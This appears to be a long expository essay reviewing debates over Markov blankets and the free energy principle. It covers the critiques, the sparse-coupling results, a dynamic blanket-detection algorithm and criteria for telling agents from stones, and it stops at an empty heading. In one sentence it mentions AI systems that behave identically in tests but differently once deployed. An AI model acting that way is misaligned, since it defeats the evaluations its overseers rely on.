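*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines how often linear systems of this kind have steady-state blankets. It uses the full four-way division and approximates the steady state for weak couplings, adding successively finer corrections. In the coarsest approximation, the inside and outside are conditionally independent. The next correction introduces a dependence whenever the same part of the interface influences both sides, unless the terms cancel. This correction adds no dependence in a one-way ring, but the ring generally loses its blanket too when the couplings are stronger. Systems with perfectly symmetric couplings keep their blankets.

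The three rooms are a poor model of an agent because they are symmetric. A recording of their temperatures would look just as natural played backwards, whereas living things take in energy and act on their surroundings in ways that have a clear direction in time.

The argument from blankets to inference also requires a restriction on solenoidal flow, the part of a system's motion that circulates among its states without changing how probable each state is. Aguilera and colleagues found that removing this circulation between the four groups forces the influences between them to be symmetric. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) show in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that, under a closely related condition, the sensory states cannot influence the inside because the inside may not influence them. The four groups then form a chain in which the sensory states no longer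 influence the inside directly, so it is hard to see why they should still be called sensory.

Biehl and colleagues also proved by counterexample that neither an interface nor a steady-state blanket implies the other. They took four variables, one for each group, and set every influence that the four-way division permits to −2/3. The inside and outside don't influence each other directly, but they still have a correlation of 0.15 given both interface variables, so the system has an interface but no steady-state blanket. For the opposite case, they changed those strengths to −1/2 and added direct influences of about −0.08 between the inside and outside. The influences cancel, which gives the system an exact steady-state blanket but no interface.

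Biehl and colleagues' other main target was the "free energy lemma" in Friston's 2013 paper. Taken literally, the lemma means that each internal state can stand for a belief about the outside, with the internal and active states moving to lower free energy. They found systems with both an interface and a steady-state blanket for which no such beliefs exist. Even where they do exist, the beliefs can be arbitrarily far from the ones Bayes's rule would give.

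Newer versions of the theory avoid these counterexamples by attaching the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket. But that state depends only on the blanket. In the three rooms it is b/2, which anyone could compute from the middle room without looking at z, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the inside and not to the interface. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the argument can be repaired, and their results don't affect models in which a designer builds an agent to minimise free energy.

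Friston, Da Costa and Parr answered an earlier version of this critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They argue that the counterexamples count against one form of the equations but not against the lemma's assumptions. They also restrict the principle to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, in which no variable is influenced by all the others, and concede that early statements of the principle did not make this restriction explicit.

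Sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket either. In a theorem from outside this debate, Boege, Drton and colleagues (2024, *Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions*) identified which steady-state independences follow from the wiring alone, in linear and nonlinear systems with independent noise. All of them follow from the independence of groups of variables that share no source of influence, where a variable counts as a source of itself. The wiring therefore guarantees no independence in the stream, where everything lies downstream of s, or in a feedback loop, where every variable lies downstream of every other. Particular coupling strengths can still produce a blanket, as they do in the rooms. But the theorem holds for any number of variables, so making the system larger will not produce a guarantee.

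*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* tests two kinds of realistic nonlinear system. The first is a pair of chaotic three-variable systems, coupled only through one variable in each. Earlier work had found a blanket there by approximating the steady state as a Gaussian, but Aguilera and his co-authors found none when they estimated the dependence directly from ten million simulated trajectories. The second kind is a network of six on-off units, which had an exact blanket when the couplings were all equal. With unequal, asymmetric couplings, networks further from equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket. Both kinds of system have only six variables, and the paper leaves open whether the results hold for larger ones.

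### Average flows and a system's history

Aguilera and colleagues' second objection, which applies even to systems with steady-state blankets, is that the theory relies on an average flow that may not describe what the system does. This flow is the rate of change averaged over all the external states that could occur with a given blanket state. Under the theory's conditions, it points downhill on free energy, and the theory uses this to show that the inside appears to infer the outside.

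In the three rooms, the average flow of s given b differs from the average rate at which the best estimate of s changes. Given b, the best estimate of s is b/2. Because b keeps changing under the influence of s, z and its own noise, this estimate moves towards zero at an average rate of b/4. The average flow of s at that value of b, however, is −b/2 + b/2, or zero.

Aguilera and colleagues simulated a system with couplings of ±0.1 and tracked both the actual best estimate of the external state and a variable driven by the average flow. The variable drifted away from the estimate in a random walk because it never corrected for the noise it had left out. Reducing the noise to a very low level did not prevent this. In a two-variable example, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it.

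They trace the problem to averaging over everything compatible with the present blanket, which discards the path by which this particular system got there. The system's next move depends on that path. They compare this to a claim that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, from which a biologist could learn little about what one animal will do next.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept the mathematics and agree that the two quantities differ. They say that unfortunate notation in a 2020 paper suggested otherwise, and deny that the principle ever needed the quantities to be equal. The reply seems fair on this point, since Aguilera and colleagues had considered this weaker reading themselves. But Aguilera and colleagues also objected that average flows are uninformative, and the reply concedes much of that objection. Ramstead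 and Sakthivadivel write that the principle is neutral on whether systems really minimise free energy or scientists can merely describe them that way, but anyone trying to find out whether a system has goals needs to know which is true.

### Sparse coupling and weak blankets

Defenders of steady-state blankets have mostly hoped to find them in large systems. In 2021 Friston and colleagues proposed the "sparse coupling conjecture", which is roughly that in large, complex systems, if one variable has no direct influence on another, the two will be conditionally independent given the rest, even if the second influences the first.

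Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derive the exact condition for linear systems. Suppose the inside has no direct influence on the outside. Then there is a steady-state blanket if and only if

Σᵢ Qₛᵢ Hᵢ_z = 0

where the sum runs over every variable except s. Q describes the solenoidal flow between pairs of variables, and H is the inverse covariance matrix. In the three rooms nothing circulates, so Q is zero and the condition holds at once. In the stream the sum is not zero.

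Heins and Da Costa concede that missing influences imply a blanket only in certain cases, and say they generally agree with Aguilera and colleagues. They add that if each variable interacts only with a few neighbours, both Q and H will be mostly zeros in a large system, so their non-zero entries will rarely coincide and the sum will usually be zero. They say that whether real systems are like this is a matter of prior assumptions. But assuming that H is mostly zeros assumes much of what the argument is supposed to establish, because the zeros in H are the conditional independences.

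Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, relaxes the definition instead. The sum above becomes a "blanket index" for a pair of variables. A strict blanket needs every index to be zero, while a weak blanket only needs them to be small compared with the largest value they could take. For a system of n variables, the chance that a given pair's index exceeds a fraction ε of that maximum is less than

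2 exp(−(n − 1) ε² / 2)

With ε = 0.1 and 101 variables, this bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. With 1,001 variables it is about 1.3%, and it shrinks rapidly as more variables are added.

The proof treats the terms in the sum as random quantities that average to zero and are largely independent. Sakthivadivel justifies this by arguing that large systems have fast and slow variables, and that the fast interactions average out over the relevant timescale. He says the result covers a particular class of complex systems, and concedes that we cannot expect strict blankets in general.

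Because the index is relative, it can be small even when the dependence is large. Suppose the sum has 10,000 terms, each equal to +h or −h at random. Its magnitude will typically be around 100h, which is 1% of the maximum but 100 times the size of any single term. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that the theorem is about relative "blanketed-ness". This may be enough for a physicist who wants to know why stones are distinct from their surroundings, but it is less useful to an investigator who needs to know whether a specific interface hides anything.

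Other writers have stated the result more boldly. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) treats blankets as rare in small systems but present in essentially all sufficiently large physical systems. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, says that Sakthivadivel proved the conjecture, but notes that the blankets are "soft", meaning not entirely sealed off from the outside. Ramstead suggests that soft blankets might even cover candle flames, which Friston had excluded in 2013. If so, the criterion has become easier to meet because it draws fewer distinctions. Ramstead also grants that critics are largely right about the limits of the steady-state approach, but points out that it is only one version of the theory.

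### The move to paths

The other main version uses path blankets. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) is mainly about an algorithm that searches for blankets. In it, Beck and Ramstead state that systems with an interface do not generally have steady-state blankets. They hold that path blankets are guaranteed, because the whole path of b, once observed, acts as a known driving force on two separate systems.

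This works for the stream and the ring but not for the rooms, even though the rooms satisfy the equations Beck and Ramstead start from. Those equations let both the inside and the outside influence b, and require only that the noise in s, b and z be independent. The path of b then drives both sides and is also evidence about what drove it, which makes the two sides statistically dependent given that path. The guarantee needs the extra condition that no single noisy variable takes input from both sides. Beck and Ramstead's special case of separate active and sensory states meets this condition.

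Given that condition, the path criterion is much better justified than the steady-state one, because it doesn't require equilibrium, symmetry or thousands of variables. But having so few requirements also makes it easy to satisfy. A path blanket follows from the wiring and the independence of the noise, so an engineer who already knows both learns nothing new by finding one. Beck and Ramstead themselves say that a blanket only indicates a possible way of dividing a system into two interacting parts.

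### Interfaces in software

Suppose two programs communicate through a shared counter that both can raise, and that background processes occasionally raise too. The log shows that the counter rose by five in the last minute. If we then learn that one program added four, we have reason to think the other added at most one. The counter's complete log makes the programs' behaviour dependent, even though the counter is their only point of contact, just as the record of the middle room did.

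If the programs instead send messages through two queues, one in each direction, the complete logs of both queues form a path blanket, provided the programs share no other source of randomness. A shared random seed would break the blanket, and a power cut that stopped both programs might too.

An engineer who looks only at the messages currently in the queues is applying something closer to the steady-state test. One program may still be working on a request that has already left the queue, while the other waits for the answer. Their states are then correlated in a way that the current messages don't explain. Many programs also run for a single task and then stop, so their statistics never settle and the steady-state condition doesn't strictly apply to them. The same pair of queues can therefore pass one test and fail the other, so whether the interface is a Markov blanket depends on which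 kind of blanket is meant.

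## A burning fuse and Newton's cradle: searching for boundaries in data

An engineer who connected two programs through two message queues already knows what lies between them. Someone who has only a recording of a system, with thousands of measurements and no wiring diagram, has to work out which measurements belong together. This is even harder if the object they are looking for moves, because the measurements that belong to it then change over time.

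Beck and Ramstead's dynamic Markov blanket detection algorithm attempts this. At each time step, it labels every measured element as part of an object, the object's boundary, or the environment. The labels can change over time, so the "object" label can follow the flame along a burning fuse.

### How the algorithm works

The elements might be particles, or points along a fuse, each with its own measurements, such as temperature and remaining fuel. The algorithm assumes that three small groups of hidden variables drive all of these measurements. One group, s, summarises the environment, b summarises the boundary and z summarises the inside of the object. Leaving out constants, and writing a prime for the next time step, they change as follows:

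s′ = A_ss s + A_sb b + noise

b′ = A_bs s + A_bb b + A_bz z + noise

z′ = A_zb b + A_zz z + noise

Each A is a table of numbers that gives the strength of one group's influence on another. The first equation has no z and the third has no s, so the object and the environment can affect each other only through the boundary. In a single table of all the influences, the missing terms are blocks of zeros in two corners. With four variables in each group, the table has 144 entries, and the algorithm fixes 32 of them at zero.

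An element's label determines which group drives its measurements. If a point on the fuse has the label "object", its temperature depends on z alone. Labels change at random with probabilities that the algorithm learns, but a label can never jump directly between "object" and "environment". An element that leaves the object must therefore pass through the boundary, much as a molecule must cross the membrane to leave a cell.

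Each label can also have several "roles", which are different ways the same hidden variables can show up in the measurements. The fuse example requires roles because the fuse's burned and unburned parts both belong to the environment but look nothing alike.

The labels and the hidden variables are both unknown at the start, and estimating either requires an estimate of the other, so the algorithm alternates between them. It estimates the probability of each label for each element from the current estimates of the hidden variables, then re-estimates the hidden variables using those probabilities. It then adjusts the tables of influences and repeats the cycle. The updates are designed to raise a score called the evidence lower bound, which is the variational free energy with its sign reversed.

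Different runs can give different answers, so Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each problem and kept the run with the highest score. If one run scores 3 higher than another, the data are about 20 times as probable under its model, provided the bound is equally tight in both runs.

The name "blanket detection" slightly overstates what this does. The zeros guarantee an interface but not a path blanket, because systems like the three rooms also satisfy these equations.

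The equations also treat s and z the same way. If there is only one object, and both groups have the same number of variables and roles, an investigator can swap the labels "object" and "environment" without changing the score. The algorithm can find a division, but a person has to decide which side is the object.

### Balls, flames, chaos and a simulated cell

Newton's cradle is a desk toy with five equal balls hanging in a row. When a ball at one end swings into the others, it stops, and the ball at the far end swings out. Beck and Ramstead simulated the toy starting with zero, one, two or three balls off to one side, and gave every ball a small random nudge. An older method, which looks for a static blanket in the forces between the balls, found a single object centred on the middle ball, no matter how many balls were swinging.

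The dynamic algorithm usually produced one of two partitions. In the more common one, the object is whichever balls are swinging, on either side, and the environment is the balls that hang nearly still. The boundary consists of balls that briefly pick up speed in a collision, so it is empty most of the time. In the less common partition, the still balls are the boundary, the swinging balls on one side are the object, and those on the other side are the environment.

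Beck and Ramstead observe that people see the toy both ways, as one pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls. That is a real advance on the static method. But a ball that hangs still is part of the environment in one partition and part of the boundary in the other, which is awkward for a realist who wants a single correct boundary. In the more common partition, the "object" passes from the leftmost ball to the rightmost without any matter moving between them. It is a pattern of motion, and the algorithm never identifies the five balls as separate objects.

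The fuse is a more impressive test, because Friston's 2013 account excluded candle flames. Beck and Ramstead modelled a line of slightly irregularly spaced fuel particles, each of which ignites at a critical temperature. They varied the fuel along the line and the supply of oxidiser over time, so some flames burned smoothly, some sped up and slowed down, and some went out. The algorithm received the temperature and the concentrations of fuel and oxidiser for 200 flames, each measured at 200 locations and 800 points in time.

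The best-scoring runs labeled the burning region as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, with a separate role for each edge. The labels moved along the fuse with each flame and disappeared when it went out. Some lower-scoring runs produced stranger labels, such as the burned stretch behind the flame as the object and the burning region as its boundary.

One result in the fuse experiment fits poorly with the free energy principle, which describes the inside of a thing as tracking the outside. The flame's internal variable mostly reflected how much heat the flame was releasing and correlated little with the flame's position. The environment's hidden variable tracked the position much better. Beck and Ramstead reasonably conclude that the environment's role deserves more attention, but the result also means that finding an "inside" does not guarantee finding where the system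 keeps its information.

The third experiment used the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos in which a single point circles one of two loops and switches between them at irregular times. The data were the point's three coordinates. The algorithm labelled the point "object" when it was near the left-hand loop, "environment" when it was near the right-hand loop and "boundary" while it was crossing over.

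There is only one element here, so the object and the environment never exist at the same time. The model keeps hidden variables for whichever is missing, but no measurement corresponds to them. The boundary separates two periods in the element's history. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading it as a phase transition, in which a single object changes its identity, and this seems a sensible use of the method. But the method can also label one region of a single chaotic trajectory an "object", so the label alone is not enough to identify an agent.

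The last experiment used Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract and repel one another depending on their distance. A random soup of particles forms something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Later the membrane grows rotating arms and the nucleus tightens. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects in a common environment, and the algorithm found five:

- the initial disordered state
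- a simple membrane
- a complex membrane
- a disordered nucleus
- a tight nucleus

The simple and complex membranes are the same membrane at different times, and the same is true of the nucleus. The algorithm gave each a new label when its behaviour changed, and it never labelled the cell as a whole. The labels of another eight particles keep changing as they drift between the nucleus and the membrane. Clark counted a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes as one persisting agent, but a method that behaves like this would probably count two. An AI agent that switches from planning to writing code might also get two labels, even if it pursues the same goal throughout.

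### Parsimony, and what it is for

Beck and Ramstead need something beyond blankets because blankets are everywhere. In a long row where each element depends on its own state and its two neighbours' states one step earlier, the state of any element at any moment has a blanket of ten variables. These are its three parents, its three children and the children's four other parents. This holds whatever the row is made of.

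There are about 10⁹⁵ ways to give three labels to 200 points on a fuse at a single moment, and many more when the boundaries can move. Finding blankets is computationally hard even when they stay still, so the algorithm doesn't attempt a full search.

Their additional principle is parsimony: they prefer the division that describes the whole system most simply, with as few hidden variables as possible. Bayesian inference does some of this automatically, because a model with unnecessary variables spreads its probability over many outcomes that never happen. On the fuse, the algorithm could use up to 12 hidden variables and 12 roles, but its answer had only about six dimensions and typically used about seven roles.

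They acknowledge that this principle comes from outside the free energy principle. To model interesting things, they write, researchers must step outside that logic and add a way to choose among blankets. They also deny that labelled objects have "some kind of metaphysical significance", and say that good labels are just useful for prediction, generalisation and compressing data. Their example is the proton, which is worth naming because anyone who knows that something is a proton can predict how it will interact without considering what goes on inside it.

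This is the instrumental reading. Writers on the free energy principle usually say that *things* minimise surprise. Beck and Ramstead instead say that calling something an object minimises the *observer's* surprise. That seems much easier to defend, but it no longer suggests that the object is inferring or wanting anything, since even a flame can be very useful to name.

If the labels are useful because they help with prediction, somebody should test them on prediction. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that this version of the algorithm is unreliable for that. One reason is that its equations are linear, so it treats any nonlinear behaviour as extra noise. Another is that its labels become less certain without new data. Suppose that at each step an element of the object or the environment has a 5% chance of becoming boundary, and a boundary element has a 5% chance of becoming object and a 5%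 chance of becoming environment. An element that is certainly part of the object now has only a 37% chance of being part of it 50 steps later, and guessing at random among the three labels would give 33%. So far, the case for the labels rests on how well they fit recorded data and how sensible they look.

Beck and Ramstead also use blankets to sort objects into types. Two objects are of the same type, in their strong sense, if the histories of their boundaries have the same statistics, whatever happens inside. They connect this with goals through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. Under the usual assumptions of that method, agents with the same long-run boundary statistics have the same reward function.

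Those assumptions include that the agent is pursuing a reward, so this method can't show that it has one. Beck and Ramstead point out that the type also depends on the environment. If two AI systems behave identically in tests but would act differently once deployed, they are assigned the same type based on the test data.

### The grasshopper that hops towards the light

Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, presented an objection by Sam Eisenstat that would rule out Markov blankets as the boundaries of almost any agent. He argued that a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, whereas agents move.

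Suppose, for example, that a grasshopper sits on a long row of cells, and the physical model has one variable for the contents of each cell at each moment. If the grasshopper always hops one cell to the right, the inside of the blanket is easy to specify. It is cell 1 at the first moment, cell 2 at the second, and so on.

Now suppose that a light appears at random on the left or the right before each hop, and the grasshopper hops towards it. After ten hops, it could be in any of 11 cells. A set of variables that is certain to contain it must include all 11, ten of which contain only ground. A smaller set will sometimes miss it. So no fixed set always contains the grasshopper and nothing else. This is because the grasshopper responds to what it senses, which is also what makes it look like an agent.

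Watching where it goes doesn't help, because a Markov blanket depends on the probabilities of everything that could happen, not on what happened in one run.

A modeller could instead include a variable for "the state of the grasshopper", wherever the grasshopper is. A blanket around that variable might work well, but the modeller would have already identified the agent before drawing the blanket.

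*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) makes a similar point about gliders, small patterns that crawl across the grid in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world. A set of variables can track a glider's movement by including different cells at different times. But a glider can also take different paths in different runs, or not appear at all, and no set of variables can account for that.

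*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* addresses this by defining an entity as a pattern, meaning particular values of particular variables at particular times. A pattern can occur in one run and not in another. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, then define what it means for such a pattern to act and perceive. The mathematics can now describe moving agents, but somebody still has to decide which of the enormous number of patterns count as entities, and Biehl and Polani treat that as a largely separate choice.

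John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied to Demski that the objection uses too narrow an idea of a blanket. The variables in a blanket can be any quantities that one could calculate from the state of the world, not just the basic variables of the physical model. "The light reaching the grasshopper's eyes" is one such quantity, which one could calculate by finding the grasshopper and reading off the light at that spot. The answer comes from different cells in different runs, but it is a single, well-defined variable. Demski accepted this and marked the original post as no longer endorsed.

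Wentworth's reply preserves the possibility that an agent's boundary is a Markov blanket, but it doesn't help much with finding the agent, because the variable's definition now includes the instruction "find the grasshopper". Wentworth granted that the simplest version of the idea is missing something about the agent's location. Eisenstat was fairly satisfied with the reply but thought it had a drawback. If a blanket can consist of any calculated quantities, it needn't match the arrows of cause and effect, so it may be unclear which parts are the agent's inputs and which are its outputs.

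*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to recover inputs and outputs. It starts with a process in two parts, X and Y, and groups together all the histories of Y that lead to the same predictions about X's next state, given X's own past. These groups are X's sensory variable. If a thermostat responds only to whether a room is above or below 20°C, rooms at 15°C and 18°C belong in the same group. Swapping X and Y in the same procedure gives the active variable. Both variables are calculated from data but keep a direction in time.

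This also removes a strange restriction on steady-state blankets, under which an agent's internal states can carry no more information about the outside than they carry about the blanket's current state. A squirrel that remembers a buried nut while looking at something else would break that rule, but Rosas and colleagues allow such memories.

However, Rosas and colleagues prove that every two-part process has exactly one causal blanket. Even a random split of a system will produce one, so its existence is not evidence of an agent, and the investigator has to supply the split. They do provide a way to compare splits, by measuring how strongly the next states of X and Y depend on each other once both pasts are known. The more dependence remains, the less suitable it is to describe the two parts as perceiving and acting on each other.

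Beck and Ramstead answer such objections by arguing that critics have mistaken a moving blanket for the absence of one. Their fuse experiment supports them, since one model labelled all the flames even though they moved at different speeds and some went out. Like Wentworth, they in effect treat s, b and z as calculated quantities, with labels that give their location in the physical system on a given run. Unlike his approach, theirs uses an algorithm that works out the labels from data, so nobody has to specify where the flame is.

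That recovers more than Wentworth's reply does, but not everything. The algorithm finds the division that gives the simplest description, which may or may not be an agent. The version Beck and Ramstead ran can also follow a grasshopper through a recording, but it doesn't model why the grasshopper turns. In the general version of the method, the boundary variables can influence how the labels change, so what a thing senses could affect where it goes. Beck and Ramstead dropped that link to make the calculations manageable.

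### Neural networks and software

Nobody appears to have published an application of this algorithm, or of a successor to it, to a neural network or to deployed software. The scripts that come with its code, *pyDMBD*, cover the four experiments, Friston's primordial soup and a flock of birds. (Beck and Ramstead do remark that unrolling the algorithm's steps into a neural network would give something like a transformer, the design behind most language models. That is an observation about how one could build the algorithm, not a use of it on a transformer.)

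The one existing successor is for product design. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) treats the surface of a cup as its blanket and adds requirements for what the object must do. The modified algorithm penalizes divisions that fail to meet them. If the data fit several boundaries equally well, the requirements determine which one is chosen, and if the data carry no information, the requirements alone determine the kind of boundary. That is fine for a designer, who is supposed to have a purpose, but an investigator of AI systems would have to make sure that the boundary came from the system and not from their own requirements.

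A separate project, Zarncke's *Unsupervised agent discovery*, is aimed more directly at AI. Its program starts with unlabelled data and groups variables that share a lot of information. It then tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into sensory, active and internal ones.

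Zarncke tried this on simulated agents, simple state machines in a shared environment. When agents interacted or shared resources, the program quickly merged them into one. It also merged agents that did exactly the same thing, so it treated solar panels in different places, all responding to the same sunlight, as a single agent. It tended to put variables that rarely changed in the wrong category.

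These would be serious faults in a search for AI agents. Copies of one model often run side by side on similar tasks, and agents that work together interact constantly. Merging them could sometimes be right, if they act as a unit, but the program would also merge the solar panels.

Zarncke says the method can't yet discover agents in real-world data. According to the Foresight Institute's page *Gunnar Zarncke* (2026), the continuing project aims to find which parts of a system are acting and what they want, partly so that regulators can detect agents without relying on the designers' descriptions. Zarncke expects agents that run on language models to be particularly hard to find, because they are spread over several computers and may depend on human operators. An unmeasured common cause could also make the program draw the boundary in the wrong place. An agent that learned something new during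 the recording, perhaps in response to the search itself, could cause further errors.

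## A stone: telling agents from things that merely persist

A method that found every boundary in a recording would find stones as well as animals. A stone has a clear edge, and the rest of the world affects its interior only through its surface. It can also stay much the same for a million years, longer than any animal has lived. Keeping its shape behind a Markov blanket therefore can't be enough to make something an agent, because by that standard stones would be better agents than people.

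A hammer blow that splits a stone destroys it, while a person who survives the same blow will heal. A defender might cite this difference to show that stones are more fragile than they look, but both ways of persisting are compatible with having a blanket. Excluding the stone therefore requires a further condition, which raises the question of how much the blanket still contributes.

### Exchanging the inside and the outside

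The definition of a blanket also treats both sides the same way. We can swap A and B in the definition of conditional independence without changing anything. Similarly, if we swap the internal states with the external ones and the sensory states with the active ones in active inference's four-way division, the division still permits every influence it permitted before.

If a woman typing in an office has a Markov blanket, so does everything that isn't her, taken together. When the two sides are exchanged, the office becomes the "agent", with her keystrokes as its sensory input and changes to what she sees on the screen as its actions. Any argument from the blanket alone that her internal states infer what is outside her would equally show that the outside infers her internal states.

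That is sometimes right. When two people play chess, each is part of the other's environment, and both are agents. But most environments consist largely of things that aren't agents, such as air and soil.

Friston and colleagues use noise to break the symmetry. In their account, random fluctuations are negligible in the organism's own states but not in the world around it, and only the noise-free side behaves as if it had preferences and wanted information. This works where the two sides differ in noise, but it wouldn't separate a program from its surroundings in a fully deterministic simulation, where neither side has any. The difference also depends partly on how a modeller describes the system, because their account allows noise in a thing's senses to be counted as a fast-changing part of the outside world instead.

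### Inert, active and strange things

Friston and colleagues classify blanketed things by what is missing from them.

The inside of an inert thing doesn't influence its blanket, so the thing has no active states. Its internal states might track the outside world perfectly, but nobody could ever tell. Their example is the interior of a black hole. They think this keeps the theory from attributing minds to everything, since its claims about minds apply only to things with active states.

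An active thing is conservative if its sensory, active and internal states have practically no random noise, and dissipative otherwise. A conservative thing responds systematically to what happens to it, so Friston and colleagues can describe its behaviour as minimising expected free energy. They add that arguably everything large is conservative, because random fluctuations average out in large objects.

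Conservative things, finally, can be ordinary or strange. In a strange thing, the active states have no direct influence on the internal states. The inside of an ordinary thing can be affected directly by what its active states are doing, but the inside of a strange thing has only the sensed results to go on. Its internal states therefore encode a belief about its own actions as well as about the world. This is why Friston and colleagues credit strange things with "apparent autonomy or agency". (The name comes from Douglas Hofstadter's "strange loops".)

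They illustrate the idea with a fish. An observer sees the fish hunting for food, but the fish believes that the water carries it to places where food enters its mouth, and its movements make this belief true. It could still learn to control its movements, but to recognise that it causes them, it would need a more elaborate model, including beliefs about how uncertain its other beliefs are.

A simulation of handwriting works the same way. The simulated writer expects a series of points to pull its finger along. Its joints move to cancel any mismatch between the movement it expects and what it feels, and the finger traces shapes that look like letters. One internal variable responds to downward strokes but not upward strokes. When the simulated writer only sees the movements, as if somebody else were writing, the same variable still responds, slightly later. The model represents a cause of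 the movement without identifying the writer as that cause.

Whether a stone counts as inert depends on how its surface is modeled. If the surface has a single temperature, it takes in heat from both sides, like the middle room of three, and is not a path blanket. Dividing the surface into two layers solves this. The outer layer exchanges heat with the air and the inner layer, and the inner layer exchanges heat with the outer layer and the core. The inner layer then meets the definition of an active state, because the core influences it directly and the air influences it only through the outer layer. A stone is also large enough for the noise in its temperature to average out, so under this model it is active and conservative.

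The stone fails only the test for strangeness, because the inner layer warms the core directly. The test is right to exclude the stone, but seems to do so only because of how heat happens to flow. The one-way ring of outside, sensory, inside and active variables meets every condition for a strange thing when only the outside variables are noisy, and four tanks of water and a pump could form such a ring. A thermostat has the same wiring, because the heater affects the thermostat only by warming the room. Friston and colleagues might accept this result, since they grant thermostats a weak form of what they call sentient behaviour. But the test can also wrongly exclude agents, because a system that reads its own actions directly, as many programs do, would count as ordinary however well it planned.

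### How far ahead a thing looks

Strange things can differ in how far ahead they look, and Friston and colleagues say they have been deliberately vague about this. Some may respond almost by reflex, as bacteria do when they swim along a chemical trail, and others may act out of curiosity about what they would find.

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, make this difference the main criterion and call it "temporal thickness", meaning how far into the past and future a system's model of the world extends. They start from the biologist Ernst Mayr's 1961 claim that a migrating bird acts purposefully because it carries a program, whereas a historical process such as evolution cannot. They replace the program with a model of consequences, and distinguish systems that lower only their present free energy from those that also compare what would happen under different courses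 of action, including courses they never take.

On this view, a goal is a future state that a system intends and may fail to reach, so "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". Having blankets nested inside other blankets is not enough either. Beni and Friston say a single cell, or natural selection as a whole, may be organised on several levels and still lack this more advanced kind of agency.

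Researchers in active inference sometimes similarly distinguish reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour. Reactive behaviour responds to the present input, as when a thermostat switches on in a cold room. Sentient behaviour, in their technical sense, depends on predicting the outcome of each available action. A heating controller might start at four o'clock because it predicts that the room will otherwise be cold at six. Intentional behaviour aims at a chosen end state and works back to the steps that could lead to it.

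On most days, a timer set for four o'clock would heat the room as well as the heating controller does. Mayr's criterion seems to count the timer as purposeful because it runs a program. Beni and Friston's criterion excludes it because it makes no comparisons, which seems better. But their criterion is hard to apply, because an observer could watch the two devices for a month of similar weather and see no difference.

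The complete class theorem, a result in statistics, makes this harder still. Friston and colleagues take it to mean that for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal. An observer who can choose those beliefs freely can therefore describe a stone rolling downhill as a planner. If that is right, an observer cannot determine temporal thickness from behaviour alone, and would have to examine the system's internals or intervene on it.

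### Reading beliefs off physical states

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, assume the system is already open. They take a machine whose workings are fully known, so an observer can say which states may follow which inputs, and ask whether the observer can consistently treat the machine's states as beliefs.

The observer needs two things. One is a model φ, which gives the probability of each input i if some hypothesis h about the hidden world is true. The other is an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis for each state y of the machine. If input i can take the machine from state y to state y′, the interpretation has to satisfy

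ψ(h | y) × φ(i | h) = P(i | y) × ψ(h | y′)

where P(i | y) is the sum of the left-hand side over all hypotheses. This is Bayes's rule, with the machine's states in place of a person's beliefs. The belief assigned to the new state must be the one that a perfect reasoner would reach from the old belief after seeing the input. (If the old belief ruled the input out entirely, the new belief can be anything.)

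One of their examples is a machine that stores a single whole number. It adds one whenever it receives the input "+1" and subtracts one whenever it receives "−1". Call these heads and tails. An observer can interpret the machine as trying to find out which of two coins somebody is tossing, one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that does so 25% of the time. When the stored number is k, the odds in favour of the first coin are 3ᵏ to 1. At k = 1 the machine "believes" in that coin with probability 0.75. After another head, Bayes's rule gives

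(0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9

which is what the formula assigns to k = 2. The interpretation is consistent at every step, even if the real inputs come from a doorbell. It depends only on how the machine works, so the beliefs it attributes to the machine can be wrong.

The condition excludes some machines. A machine with finitely many states, for example, has only trivial interpretations if noise can take it from any state to any other after any input. But a machine that passes usually has more than one interpretation. Virgo and his co-authors describe a second machine that counts heads and tails separately. An observer can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias. Because the two counts determine the difference between them, the two-coin interpretation fits equally well.

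Suppose this machine has counted 60 heads and 40 tails. On the first interpretation, if it started by treating all biases as equally likely, it now believes the coin lands heads about 60% of the time. On the second, it is sure, at odds of about 3.5 billion to 1, that the coin lands heads 75% of the time. Both interpretations fit the machine's workings perfectly. Virgo and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose between them by examining those workings alone, though it might help to know what a designer intended or what evolution selected for.

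The stone passes this test too. Suppose its core temperature moves a tenth of the way towards its surface temperature every hour. If the core is at 10°C and the surface at 20°C, the core will be at 11°C an hour later. The Kalman filter, a method for estimating a drifting quantity from noisy readings, updates its estimate by the same rule when the variance of the hourly drift is one ninetieth of the variance of the reading errors. An observer can therefore interpret the core's temperature as an estimate of some hidden, drifting temperature, and this interpretation satisfies the version of the consistency condition that lets the hidden world change.

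The observer can also choose how confident the stone's supposed belief is, without changing anything about the stone. If the observer assumes typical reading errors of one degree, the belief about the hidden temperature is uncertain by about a third of a degree, and if the observer assumes errors of ten degrees, it is uncertain by about three.

### Adding goals

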